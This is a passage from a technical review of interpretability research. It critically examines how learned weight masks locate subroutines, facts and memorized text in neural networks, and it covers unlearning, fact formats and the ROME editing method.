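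They found the same kind of failure on the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level problems in text form. They trained a separate transformer for each of five tasks: adding or subtracting numbers, solving linear equations, differentiating, sorting, and collecting the terms of a polynomial. They trained the transformers on all difficulty levels, but the masks only on easy problems. Accuracy on hard problems dropped in every task. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret because the hard sets may include some easy problems.

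Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned separate weights for particular combinations instead of reusable rules, since the same rules apply to the easy and the hard cases. The failed tests alone don't establish this, because mask training deletes any weight that the restricted data doesn't need, and such a weight can still be part of a general rule.

For example, a network might add long numbers with a single general column adder and use other weights to bring each column's digits to it. If a mask trains only on three-digit numbers, the weights that bring in the fourth column's digits never affect the loss, so the mask drops them. The masked network then fails on four-digit numbers, even though the original network's rule was general and the adder is still intact.

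SCAN has the same problem. A network might have one rule for "twice" and a few weights that connect "jump" to it. The restricted training set never uses those connections, so mask training can remove them. The researchers' account of routing makes such connections quite likely. A failed test therefore shows that some weights matter only for the held-back cases, but those weights could either store memorized patterns or connect the cases to a shared rule.

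The LSTM's output layer provides more direct evidence for memorized patterns. Mask training on the "add jump" set removed almost half of the weights leading to the output JUMP. If the network always produced JUMP in the same way, the command "jump" should need roughly the same output weights as "jump twice". The removal of these weights suggests that different internal signals trigger JUMP in different commands. However, the mask may also have kept fewer weights because a one-word command is easy to get right. One could test this by exempting the connections that carry "jump" from the penalty and checking whether the network still executes "jump twice" correctly.

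### Looking for subroutines

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Break It Down* that Csordás and colleagues never searched for subnetworks that carry out the rules themselves, such as one that repeats any action. Lepori and colleagues looked for such subnetworks in networks trained on tasks with two parts.

In their image task, a network is given four pictures and has to find the odd one out. In three of them, one shape lies inside another and touches it. The fourth breaks one of these conditions. A network could solve the task with a template for the whole arrangement, or with two subroutines that check "inside" and "contact" separately. Two further tasks each combine one of these subroutines with a check on the number of shapes. For language, the network has to find the sentence that breaks a grammatical rule, such as that both the subject and the verb must be singular.

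Lepori and colleagues first trained the network on the full task and froze it. They then trained a mask on one subroutine while the other varied freely. If the network is modular, the subnetwork should do better on examples that depend on its own subroutine, and the remaining model should do better on examples that depend on the other. They tested both predictions on two image networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, and on BERT-Small, a four-layer language model. For each task they trained three networks, with three masks per subroutine in each.

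The subnetworks showed a significant difference between the two kinds of examples in all 16 combinations of network type, task and subroutine, but the remaining models did so in only eight. In ResNet50, both subroutines of the inside-and-number task appeared modular, but only the contact subroutine did in the number-and-contact task.

A control with untrained networks confirmed that the second test is more informative. Masks over random weights also produced subnetworks that handled one subroutine and not the other, but removing these subnetworks did not produce the expected pattern. In the random ResNet50 networks, removing them reduced accuracy to chance on everything. Three of the six results for trained ResNet50 networks did not differ significantly from this control.

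The way the researchers chose their masks also favoured modularity. For each network and subroutine, they tried 24 combinations of learning rate, starting value and first layer to mask. Among the subnetworks that reached 90% accuracy, they chose the one whose removal best separated the two subroutines. They used different data for the final test, which protects against lucky scores, but the results still describe the most modular of many candidate masks. The random networks used the settings chosen for the trained networks, so they did not benefit from a search of their own.

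The masks also differed in size, with those in BERT-Small selecting between 0.2% and 40% of the available weights. Lepori and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 handles contact in a small subnetwork and number in a more diffuse one, but their weight counts don't fit that explanation well. In two of the three networks trained on this task, the contact masks selected 31–42% of the available weights and the number masks selected at most about 2.5%.

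Removing a subnetwork separated the subroutines more reliably when BERT-Small started from pretrained weights than in models trained from scratch. Pretraining did not have this benefit in the image networks.

In each task of *Break It Down*, both subroutines work on the same input and the network needs each only once. The experiments therefore test specialization, and the results are mixed but partly positive, much like those for addition and multiplication. They don't test whether a network that needs "inside" in two places would learn it once or twice, so they don't contradict the failure to reuse addition.

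A later experiment comes closer to testing reuse. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a small transformer on two arithmetic tasks with inputs a, b and c. Both tasks require the remainder when a is divided by 29. The first also requires the remainder when b is divided by 31, and the second the remainder when c is divided by 23. The researchers trained masks over neurons to find those that compute each remainder.

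Removing the neurons for the remainder of the input *a* destroyed performance on both tasks, whichever task the researchers had used to find them. Removing those for *b* destroyed performance on the first task but left some on the second, and removing those for *c* had the opposite effect. The network had therefore learned the shared step once and used it for both tasks. But *a* always arrived in the same place, so the network never had to route it, whereas in double addition the second pair of numbers entered through different units. Together, the two results support the view that shared inputs lead to shared weights.

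### What makes networks share or separate

Reinforcement learning provides a more extreme case of sharing. In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) trained weight masks on networks that steer an agent towards a chosen target. The targets were objects of four colours in a simple grid world and animals such as crabs and octopuses in an underwater simulator. A few context inputs specified the target, and all tasks shared the same other inputs and outputs.

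Of the weights that at least one task used, 96.8% in the grid world and 98.2% underwater served every task. Only about 1.5% were specific to a task, and more than four fifths of those came from the context inputs. These figures probably overstate the sharing, although extensive sharing is plausible for tasks that differ only in their target. The masks removed only 13% of the weights in the grid world and 33% underwater, so the penalty may have been too weak. The underwater network had also learned a rather poor strategy that worked about equally well for all targets, which left little specialization to find. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested removing the context connections from the full network.

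Limiting the connections inside a network can push it towards specialization, but the limits may have to be severe. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) joined two recurrent networks of 100 neurons each and gave each half one handwritten digit. The combined network had to return one digit if both were even or both odd, and the other digit if not. One bit of communication between the halves was enough for this task, so each half could specialize in its own digit.

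Béna and Goodman trained a mask for recognizing each digit, selecting 5% of the weights, and counted how many of the selected weights lay in that digit's half of the network. By this count, specialization rose substantially only when fewer than about 11% of the possible connections between the halves existed. By two other measures, one based on retraining and one on correlated activity, it did so only when fewer than 1% existed. A network can therefore have a modular structure without its modules specializing in different functions.

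Penalizing the weights during training has a similar effect without any built-in division. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from seven-bit inputs. They set each weight to zero on its own, rather than learning masks, and measured how much each of the five outputs changed. For each function, they then selected at most the top quarter of weights in every layer.

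They also scored how strongly the importance of the selected weights was concentrated on single functions. At the end of training, the median score in the deepest hidden block was 0.28 with no penalty and 0.88 with a moderately strong one. Pressure to economize on weights thus increased specialization near the output. The first block remained mostly shared, with the functions still processing their common inputs together.

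Shi and colleagues then recombined the subnetworks without retraining. They fed a and b to the addition subnetwork, rounded its output to bits, and fed the result, along with a, to the multiplication subnetwork. At the two stronger penalties they report, the combined subnetworks computed a(a + b) at least as accurately as the full network. Accuracy is the share of output bits that are correct, so guessing would score about 50%.

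The experiment shows that the parts can be reused when researchers do the routing between them. The researchers read off the sum, put it into the standard input format and passed it on, which is the step that Csordás and colleagues believe is hard for networks to learn. The experiment doesn't show whether the original network used its own addition weights when it computed a(a + b).

Even a complete overlap of weights would not prove that two functions are inseparable. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and tried to disable one task while sparing another. They scored the separation with an index that accounts for both intended and collateral damage. In one type of network, removing the neurons most associated with each task gave an index of 0.00. Removing directions in the network's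 activity, which are weighted combinations of many neurons, raised it to as much as 0.47. A weight mask can't select such directions, because each weight connects two particular neurons. Functions separable in this way could still use nearly all the same weights.

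## Finding the weights a language model needs for particular facts

A pretrained language model learns thousands of facts by learning to predict text. Bayazit and colleagues hypothesize that any piece of this knowledge depends on a limited subset of the model's weights. To find that subset, they train masks that select which weights to remove, using a loss with four parts.

### Target facts and control data

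The target facts come from two databases, WordNet and ConceptNet, the second of which covers everyday knowledge. The seven WordNet sets contain 11 to 19 triplets each, all with the relation IsA, such as "An indicator is a type of signal". The three ConceptNet sets each contain 36 to 40 triplets and mix 12 to 15 relations, as in "A fruit can be eaten". The researchers built each set by starting from one concept and following random chains of up to three links through the database, so the facts in a set concern related things.

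The control data combines a large collection of other facts from the same database (for WordNet, 9,751 for training and 50 for validation) with ordinary text from Wikipedia. No control fact shares an entity with any target set. This keeps the two goals from contradicting each other, but it also makes specificity easier to achieve. For example, if a mask lowered the probability of "restaurant" in every context, the control facts would not show it.

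The models are the four sizes of GPT-2, with 117 million, 345 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The masks cover only the weight matrices in the upper half of the layers.

### The four losses

Let f(x, θ) be the model's probabilities for the next token after the prompt x. Three of the four losses use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q is from a reference distribution P:

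D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v)),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

The suppression loss applies to the target facts:

L_suppress = D(U ‖ f(x, (1 − m) ⊙ θ)),

where U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Without this loss, nothing would push the mask towards the target facts.

Because the loss measures distance from a uniform distribution, it penalizes a confident wrong answer as well as a confident right one. Suppose the vocabulary had only four words, and the model completed "A cafe is a" with "restaurant" at a probability of 0.7 and with each of the others at 0.1. The loss would be 0.43. If a mask made the model answer "vehicle" with a probability of 0.97, leaving 0.01 for each of the others, the loss would rise to 2.08, even though the model had stopped giving the right answer. The loss reaches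 zero only when all four words are equally probable.

Indifference also requires more than forgetting a fact. A model without the fact that a cafe is a restaurant should still give nouns a high probability after "A cafe is a", but the uniform reference gives "of" the same probability as "restaurant". The easiest way to lower this loss is to disrupt the model's predictions for such prompts in general.

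Two maintenance losses prevent this. They have the same formula,

L_maintain = D(f(x, θ) ‖ f(x, (1 − m) ⊙ θ)),

but one takes its prompts from the control facts and the other from ordinary text. The first keeps the mask from suppressing all facts that have the same format, and the second keeps it from damaging language in general. The reference is whatever the original model predicted, right or wrong, so these losses preserve its mistakes along with its knowledge.

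The sparsity loss is the penalty described earlier, which keeps irrelevant weights out of the selection. With N for the number of maskable weights, it is

L_sparsity = (1/N) Σ σ(l_i).

The total loss is

L = 1.5 L_suppress + L_maintain-facts + L_maintain-text + λ L_sparsity,

where λ rises from 2 to 3 during training. At every step, the mask for the smallest GPT-2 trains on the complete target set, 250 control facts and ten stretches of 512 tokens of text.

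### Dropping one loss at a time

Bayazit and colleagues tested three of the losses by leaving each out in turn. The table gives the changes in perplexity after removing the selected weights from the smallest GPT-2, averaged over three target sets and two random seeds.

| Loss left out | Weights selected | Target facts | Control facts | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | +378 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
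| Suppression | 0.5% | −7 | −3.2 | +0.2 |
| Maintenance on text | 0.8% | +260 | +9.0 | +25.9 |
| Maintenance on facts | 0.2% | +21,141 | +1,697.5 | +0.2 |

Without the suppression loss, the model became slightly better at the target facts. Without the loss on text, perplexity on ordinary text rose by 26, and the effect on the target facts varied widely, from −1.5 to +402.

In the last row, the mask was learned without a requirement to preserve other facts. Removing 0.2% of the maskable weights ruined the model's answers to target and control facts alike, but hardly changed its perplexity on ordinary text. A researcher who had used only ordinary text as a control would have concluded that the mask was highly specific, when it had disabled the model's ability to complete factual sentences of this kind. A claim of specificity is therefore weak unless the control data closely resemble the target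 data.

### Results for the smallest GPT-2

With all four losses, the masks selected 1.4% of the maskable weights for the WordNet sets and 0.9% for the ConceptNet sets. The random masks in the table remove the same share of each weight matrix as the learned ones.

| | Target facts | Control facts | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet: intact model | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Learned mask | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
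| Random mask | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| ConceptNet: intact model | 429.0 | 172.3 | 37.7 |
| Learned mask | +636.4 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| Random mask | +21.0 | +14.6 | +1.5 |

The learned masks damaged the target facts far more than random masks did, and damaged everything else less. Masks over whole neurons also suppressed the target facts, but harmed the control facts more.

Facts about magnitude account for more than half of the average rise in perplexity across the WordNet sets. Perplexity rose by 2,217 for that set, compared with 62 for buildings, 105 for communication and 222 for representation. Without the magnitude set, the average rise would be 320. Log-probabilities are less sensitive to such outliers. By that measure, removing the selected weights cut the probability of the right word to about a third of its original value on average, with individual sets ranging from roughly a half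 to an eighth.

Masking makes the facts less accessible but does not erase them. The masked model's average perplexity on the WordNet targets is around 750, compared with about 50,000 for a model that guesses at random among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. The right word's average rank among the model's predictions fell from about 45th to about 366th.

The upper six layers of this model contain about 42 million maskable weights, so 1.4% is roughly 600,000 weights for a set of about 14 facts, or about 40,000 per fact. That is a small part of the network, but a large number of weights for a fact as simple as "A region is a location".

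The masks may partly suppress words rather than facts. The 19 facts about locations have only seven different answers, and so do the 12 facts about magnitudes. A mask could suppress either set by making its seven answers less likely in every context, and this would not show up on the control facts, which contain none of the target entities. These two sets showed the largest rises in perplexity, but they were also among the three with the highest perplexity to begin with, so the pattern is only suggestive. Testing the remaining model on other true sentences that end in the same words would help show whether the masks suppress the words themselves.

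The figures also depend on how the researchers chose their masks. They looked for a point in training at which perplexity had risen by at least 35 on the target facts, but by no more than 5 on the control facts and 1 on text. If no point met these limits, they relaxed the limits on the control data in steps, and if that failed, they used the mask from the end of training. The published changes on control facts come from the validation set. If the selection used the same facts, as is usual, the small changes are partly due to the selection. The rule can't have created the large effects on the target facts, since it required a rise of only 35 to 50.

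### Adding and restoring weights

If a mask suppressed the facts only through a lucky combination of removed weights, disturbing that combination should bring the facts back. Bayazit and colleagues tested this by randomly removing more weights from the remaining model, in steps of 0.5%. The target facts did not return significantly.

The researchers also did the reverse and restored some of the selected weights at random. Perplexity on the control facts and on text first rose and fell only later, even though each restored weight brings the model closer to the original. The researchers attribute this to slight overfitting to the maintenance losses. The initial rise also suggests that some of the removed weights matter for the control data and that their effects cancel out when all of them are missing. If so, the near-zero change on control facts overstates how specific the individual weights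 are.

The selected weights were densest in layers 7 and 12, the first and last layers the masks could reach, and especially in the attention parts of these layers. No mask removed a complete row or column of a weight matrix, so none worked by switching off a whole neuron. Given the density in layer 7, the masks might also have selected many weights just below it if they could have reached them.

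### Larger versions of GPT-2

For the three larger models, Bayazit and colleagues used the sets about communication, location and representation, with two random seeds each. The table compares these models with the smallest model on the same sets.

| Model | Weights selected | Target facts, intact model | Target facts, learned mask | Target facts, random mask | Control facts, learned mask | Control facts, random mask |
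|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 1.2% | 168 | +379 | +24 | +0.7 | +17.0 |
| 345 million | 3.6% | 97 | +256 | +32 | +2.5 | +9.2 |
| 774 million | 1.8% | 101 | +5,780 | +7 | +3.2 | +2.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 75 | +537 | +2 | +3.2 | +0.1 |

The method works at all four model sizes, but the effect does not grow steadily with size and varies a lot between runs. In the 774-million-parameter model, the two runs on representation raised perplexity by about 3,000 and 23,700. In the 345-million-parameter model, one of the two runs on communication failed, lowering perplexity on the target facts by 2.5 instead of raising it.

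In the largest model, removing the selected weights raised perplexity on control facts more than removing random weights did, whereas in the smallest model it raised it less. Random removal barely affected the largest model, presumably because a larger network can better tolerate losing 0.7% of the weights in half its layers. Removing the weights selected by the learned masks raised perplexity on control facts by 3.2, about 10% of the original value, which is minor next to the eightfold rise on the target facts.

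### Other wordings

All these results use the wording the mask was trained on, which is also the wording that gave the original model its lowest perplexity. A mask might therefore disrupt one sentence pattern but leave the model able to produce the fact in others. To test this, the researchers tried 20 new wordings on the smallest GPT-2. Perplexity rose by 492 for the communication set, 685 for location and 916 for representation, while on control facts it changed by +3, −33 and −7 respectively.

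Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the suppression generalizes to new wordings, but the intact model barely expressed the facts in those wordings, so there was little to suppress. Its average perplexity on the target facts was 3,231, equivalent to a probability of about 0.03% for the right word. Masking raised this by about 700 on average. The increases look as large as those in the original wording, but they amount to only roughly a fifth of the starting level, whereas perplexity on these three sets more than tripled in the original wording. Random masks raised it by about a seventh in the original wording, and the paraphrase test includes no random masks for comparison. The results are compatible with a mask that suppresses the fact in every wording, but a model that can reliably answer the same question in several forms would allow a much better test.

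### Fine-tuning after the removal

If the selected weights carry knowledge, removing them should also hurt the model on a later task that needs that knowledge. Bayazit and colleagues tested this with CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions built from ConceptNet. They could identify a corresponding triplet with a one-token answer for 363 of the 1,221 test questions. They trained masks to suppress these triplets in the smallest GPT-2, removed the selected weights, and fine-tuned the remaining model on the usual training questions.

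They used three kinds of fine-tuning. Head tuning freezes the language model and trains only a new output layer that chooses among the options. LoRA also freezes the original weights but adds small trainable matrices to every layer. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, including those the mask set to zero. The table shows accuracy on the 363 questions for the intact model and the change in percentage points for the masked ones, averaged over three seeds.

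| Fine-tuning | Intact model | Learned mask | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head tuning | 37.2% | −14.4 | −3.2 |
| LoRA | 48.7% | −4.0 | −1.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 42.8% | −3.6 | +2.4 |

With head tuning, the model's accuracy fell to 22.8%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. On the development questions, which the mask did not target, it lost only 1.7 points. These results are good evidence that the selected weights affect more than one sentence template, because the questions look nothing like the prompts used to train the mask.

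The researchers also split the 363 questions into halves and trained a separate mask for each. Under head tuning, the mask for the first half lowered the score by 15.1 points on its own questions and 7.0 on the other half, while the mask for the second half lowered it by 9.9 and 7.3. The masks are therefore partly specific to their own facts. The drop on the other half is hard to interpret, since one of the random masks lowered the score on the second half by 8.0 points.

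Fine-tuning the rest of the model removed most of the damage. After LoRA, the learned mask was only 2.2 points worse than a random one, or about eight questions. After full fine-tuning, the gap was 6.0 points, or about 22 questions, so the model recovered less than the raw drop of 3.6 points suggests.

In head tuning, the new output layer can use only what the frozen model still computes. Full fine-tuning, however, can give the zeroed weights new values, and LoRA adds matrices to the original ones, so the combined weight at a masked position is no longer zero. The selected weights were therefore necessary for the pretrained model, but a modest amount of further training can largely replace them.

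This could happen in two ways. The model may learn the missing facts again from the training questions, which cover similar everyday concepts. Or the remaining weights may still hold much of the knowledge, and fine-tuning may only restore access to it. The second explanation fits the finding that masks for the same facts from different random seeds share only 3–4% of their weights, but the CommonsenseQA results are consistent with both.

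Research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget certain data, raises the same question. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several studies in which models regained supposedly forgotten knowledge after modest further training, and takes this as a sign that unlearning tends to suppress knowledge rather than remove it.

One experiment rules out most relearning. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, restricting the updates from each group's details to a random 5% of the maskable weights. They then applied several unlearning methods and fine-tuned the models on details of other people. Some of the forgotten people's email addresses came back, even though the fine-tuning data contained no information about them. Email addresses can be partly guessed from names, but guessing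 alone would not explain why the amount that returned depended heavily on the unlearning method.

Boglioni and colleagues forced each detail into a known set of weights. The least information came back when they restricted unlearning to those weights, although the best ordinary method did equally well for phone and licence numbers. By analogy, the strong recovery on CommonsenseQA suggests that the masks missed part of what supports the facts. The analogy is loose, because ordinary pretraining doesn't limit where a fact is stored.

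### Weight masks in larger models

GPT-2 is old and small by current standards, and Bayazit and colleagues note that they did not test other architectures or models of around 7 billion parameters. Later studies have applied weight masks to larger models, but with somewhat different targets.

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) used the closest method in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*. They trained masks on two models from the open Pythia family, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to find the weights that let a model recite passages from its training data verbatim. One version of the method selected weights based only on whether they matter for the memorized passages. The other, BalancedSubnet, also penalized selecting weights that matter for other text, much like a maintenance loss.

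The simple mask cut the share of tested passages that the larger model could recite from 89% to 3%, and BalancedSubnet cut it to 7%. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.5 to 29.4 with the simple mask but only to 22.7 with BalancedSubnet. The pattern was the same in the smaller model. In the GPT-2 ablation, a mask without a maintenance loss also removed too much. BalancedSubnet was also fast, taking less than four minutes on the larger model. However, a model that can no longer recite a passage word for word can still know the facts in it.

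Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, also studied memorized passages in Pythia models, but without learning a mask. They calculated how much the changes to different parameters during training had helped the model predict each passage. Intervening on a small set of the most influential parameters destroyed the memorization in the final model. Most of these parameters were in the lower layers, where the GPT-2 masks could not select weights. Facts and verbatim passages may rely on different layers, but this result is another reason not to assume that the upper-layer masks include every weight a fact depends on.

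*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) shows that learned weight masks can also isolate a much simpler kind of knowledge in models with more than a billion parameters. The masks were trained to keep only the weights needed to predict the next token from the current one alone. The match to these predictions stopped improving at about 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model. This experiment tests whether the kept weights are sufficient for the predictions, but they may also serve other functions.

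In 2026, Holmov and colleagues trained masks over single weights in matrices that had been edited to change a fact, aiming to recover the original answer. The same year, Elhelo and colleagues adapted the GPT-2 method to models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, masking neurons and attention heads instead of single weights. They trained a separate mask for each combination of a fact and a task. This removes another limitation of the GPT-2 experiments, because a mask trained on 16 facts at once doesn't show which weights serve which fact, or whether some serve only what the facts have in common.

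The restriction to one-token answers limits the GPT-2 results. It excluded more than half of the CommonsenseQA test questions and would exclude most names of people and many dates. The WordNet facts are also closer to word meanings than to facts about the world. A model may store "A chart is a map" differently from a person's place of birth, which might have appeared in only a few training documents.

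## Facts queried in different formats and facts changed by editing

Bayazit and colleagues prompted GPT-2 for every fact in the same format, a sentence missing its last word. Elhelo and colleagues used learned masks to test whether a language model uses the same weights to complete "The capital of France is", to answer "What is the capital of France?", and to answer a multiple-choice version of that question. Holmov and colleagues trained masks on models in which an editing method had replaced a fact, to find out what had happened to the original fact.

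### One mask for each fact and format

Elhelo and colleagues used five sets of triplets, such as countries and their capitals or musicians and their instruments. They queried each fact in five formats: an open question, a sentence with a gap, a choice among four answers, a question asking which of two answers is wrong, and a statement to judge as true or false. For three of the sets, they added a question that takes two steps. They kept only facts that the model answered well in every format, so the results describe well-known facts.

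Each combination of fact and format has its own mask, which selects whole neurons and attention heads rather than single weights. Two masks with no neurons or heads in common also have no weights in common, but a shared neuron or head doesn't show that both combinations depend on the same weights within it.

The loss has four parts. Let p(f, t) be the intact model's probability of the right answer for fact f in format t, and p_m(f, t) the same probability after removing the selected components. For the target fact f* and format t*, the necessity loss is

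L_nec = (p_m(f*, t*) − τ)²,

where τ is the chance level: 0 if the model has to produce the answer itself, 0.25 with four options and 0.5 with two. When there are options, a further term raises the combined probability of the wrong ones to 1 − τ. The model should then still pick an option but do no better than guessing. This is a more precise goal than in the GPT-2 experiments, which aimed for a uniform distribution over all words.

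For the sufficiency loss, the researchers replace the subject of the question with placeholder letters, so that "France" becomes "xx" and the model can't tell which country the question is about. They run the model on the original question, record the activity of the selected components, and insert it into a run on the corrupted question. This is called patching. With p̃_m for the resulting probability, the loss is

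L_suff = (p̃_m(f*, t*) − p(f*, t*))².

"Sufficient" has a weaker meaning here than in the earlier sections because the rest of the model stays switched on. Success shows that the selected components can supply the missing information about the fact, not that they could answer the question alone.

The specificity loss sums the squared changes in probability for other facts in the same format and for the same fact in other formats. The loss also applies to patching, which should not restore the answers to any of those other questions. A sparsity penalty keeps the selection small.

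The researchers trained each mask on five wordings per format and tested it on two others. For the official languages of countries, in a 7-billion-parameter model called OLMo-2, removing the selected components lowered accuracy on the target by 29–89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Patching recovered 69–102% of the accuracy lost to the corruption. (A value above 100% means that the patched model did slightly better than the intact one.)

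In Gemma-2, with 27 billion parameters, accuracy on the target dropped by 10% to 93% and changed by at most 2% elsewhere. The one clear exception to the separation was official languages, where patching the components for the sentence with a gap also recovered 45% of the accuracy on the open question.

Elhelo and colleagues summarize each mask in an entanglement score:

E = ⅓ [(1 − drop on the target) + average change on other facts + average change in other formats].

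A perfect mask scores 0. The average score was 0.11 for generation formats, in which the model produces the answer, and 0.21 for discrimination formats, in which it chooses an option or judges a statement. True-or-false statements had the highest score, 0.25.

A mask that selects nothing scores 0.33, so a score of 0.25 is closer to that of an empty mask than to that of a perfect one. With no side effects, a score of 0.25 would mean a drop of only 25% on the target. The researchers attribute such weak drops to overlap, since the specificity loss stops a mask from suppressing a target that it can't separate from the rest. The necessity loss may also contribute. With two options, it is lowest when each has a probability of one half, and a tiny difference then determines whether the model's answer counts as right.

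### Does each format have its own copy of the fact?

The researchers conclude that the same fact is encoded separately for different formats. The masks alone don't establish this, because the specificity loss is lowest when a mask selects no weights that other formats depend on. If a fact were stored in one place, with a separate route from there to each format, each mask would select weights in its format's route and none in the store.

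In the toy network with two lamps, let lamps P and Q stand for two formats of one fact. Removing *b* darkens only P, and restoring the signal through *b* with the input switched off lights only P. The same holds for *c* and *d* together and lamp Q. The mask that selects *b* and the mask that selects *c* and *d* are therefore necessary, sufficient in the patching sense, and specific, and they have no weights in common. Both lamps also use weight *a*, but no mask could select it, because restoring its signal would light both lamps.

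Elhelo and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. Removing a general route for one format should impair recall of every fact in that format, and removing a store shared across formats should impair recall of the fact in every format. Neither happened, so the selected components must depend on both the fact and the format. The researchers add that a route serving only one fact already encodes which fact it serves, so the distinction between storage and route makes no difference.

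That point is fair for the components the masks selected, and it rules out the simplest version of a shared store with general-purpose routes. But it provides little evidence about the components the masks did not select, which could include a store that several formats share.

As with the GPT-2 masks, some of the components selected for generation formats may make the answer word more likely in general rather than help recall the fact. No two countries in the data share a capital, so a mask that made "Paris" less likely in every open question would look specific to France. Sets in which several facts have the same answer offer a partial check. Musicians and their instruments had the highest entanglement in two of the three main models, which would fit this explanation, but entanglement was not unusually high for landmarks and their countries.

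The training procedure also favoured disjoint masks. The researchers trained the masks for each fact one after another and barred each mask from selecting components that an earlier one had selected, so the masks could not overlap. When they retrained the masks without this rule, the drops and recoveries were similar and the masks were still almost disjoint. The average IoU between formats was 0.05 for neurons and 0.006 for heads, compared with 0.004 for random sets of neurons from the same layers and almost zero for random heads.

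This answers the objection to the exclusion rule, but the masks were still trained with the specificity loss. A better test would drop the part of that loss that protects other formats and measure the overlap again. The researchers came close to this in a smaller experiment, where each mask protected only one other format. The damage those masks do to the unprotected formats would show how much of the separation comes from the loss.

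A low overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing how much two masks for the same fact in the same format would share. GPT-2 masks from different random seeds overlapped by 3–4%, so an IoU of 0.05 need not be due to the format. The comparison is rough, because those masks selected single weights and covered whole sets of facts. Elhelo and colleagues leave open how many different sets of components could serve one fact in one format.

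### When facts appear during training

Elhelo and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on masks. They tested 105 published copies of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, saved at different points in its training, on 230 facts in six formats. They counted a fact as known in a format once the model's average probability for the right answer, adjusted for guessing, exceeded 0.6.

If all formats used one store, a fact the model can produce in one format should be available in any other format it has learned. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable combinations, the fact was not available by the expected time. The share was 50.3% for a 32-billion-parameter version. Stricter and looser thresholds gave 49–51% for the smaller model and 34–45% for the larger one.

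These percentages probably exaggerate the separation. The researchers considered a format learned as soon as the model could recall 25% of the facts in it, so the model may still fail to recall up to three quarters of them in that format. Each of those facts that it can recall in another format counts as evidence against a shared store, but the model may have missed it only because it isn't good at the format yet.

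Some formats also require less knowledge than others. Facts that the model answered correctly in a discrimination format appeared on time in other formats in only 3–42% of cases, excluding true-or-false statements. For facts it answered correctly in a generation format, the range was 40–90%. A single store would produce the same asymmetry if a weak entry were enough to recognize an answer but not to produce it. A single store less easily explains why a model that can name a capital fails to pick it from a list.

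A statistical test supports a similar conclusion. Elhelo and colleagues argue that if one store served all formats, the logarithm of the probability of the right answer should be the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the format. They reject this additive model at every checkpoint. At the final checkpoint, particular combinations of fact and format explain 23% of the variance, up from 4% early in training. The fact alone explains 35%, and different wordings of the same question explain 39%. However, the additive model is a strict version of the shared-store hypothesis, and a shared store that can be read more reliably through some formats than others would also fail the test.

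### Chain of thought

Models often answer better when they first write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought). Elhelo and colleagues suspected that this helps partly because the written steps state the fact in a different format from the question. They removed the components they had found and compared direct answers with answers after a chain of thought.

When Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters was tested on facts about landmarks, removing the components for the format being tested lowered the accuracy of direct answers by 20–72%, but that of answers after a chain of thought by only 12–30%. Removing the components for another format lowered the accuracy of direct answers by at most 8% and that of answers after a chain of thought by 11–31%.

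Because mask training protected only direct answers, the second result suggests that components selected for one format also contribute to the same fact when the model reasons its way to the answer. But the researchers report the most harmful other format for each fact, which makes the losses look larger. A chain of thought of up to 200 tokens also gives any damage more opportunities to cause an error. Removing random sets of components of the same size would show how much of the loss is due to this effect.

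### How ROME and MEMIT change a fact

Model editing changes a fact in a trained model without retraining it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed one of the best-known methods, ROME (rank-one model editing), from an experiment on where GPT-2 recalls facts. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gave the answer "Seattle". They then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token mattered most. Restoring an MLP's output there raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for attention at the same token.

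An MLP has two weight matrices. One sets the activity of the neurons, and the other, W, turns this activity into the MLP's output. ROME treats W as a memory that returns a value v for a key k, where the key is the pattern of neuron activity for a subject and the value is the output that carries the fact. An edit takes three steps:

1. Average the neuron activity at the last token of the subject over many short texts. This gives the key k*.
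2. Search for an output v* that makes the model give the new answer, while changing as little as possible what it says about the subject in general.
3. Change W so that k* now produces v*.

The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*),

where C describes how keys are normally distributed and limits the side effects on other facts. For example, let C be the identity matrix, k* = (1, 2), the old output (3, 1) and the desired output (8, −4). The difference is (5, −5) and k*ᵀk* is 5, so Λ = (1, −1). The edit adds 1 and 2 to the top row of W and −1 and −2 to the bottom row. A key at right angles to k*, such as (2, −1), still produces its old output.

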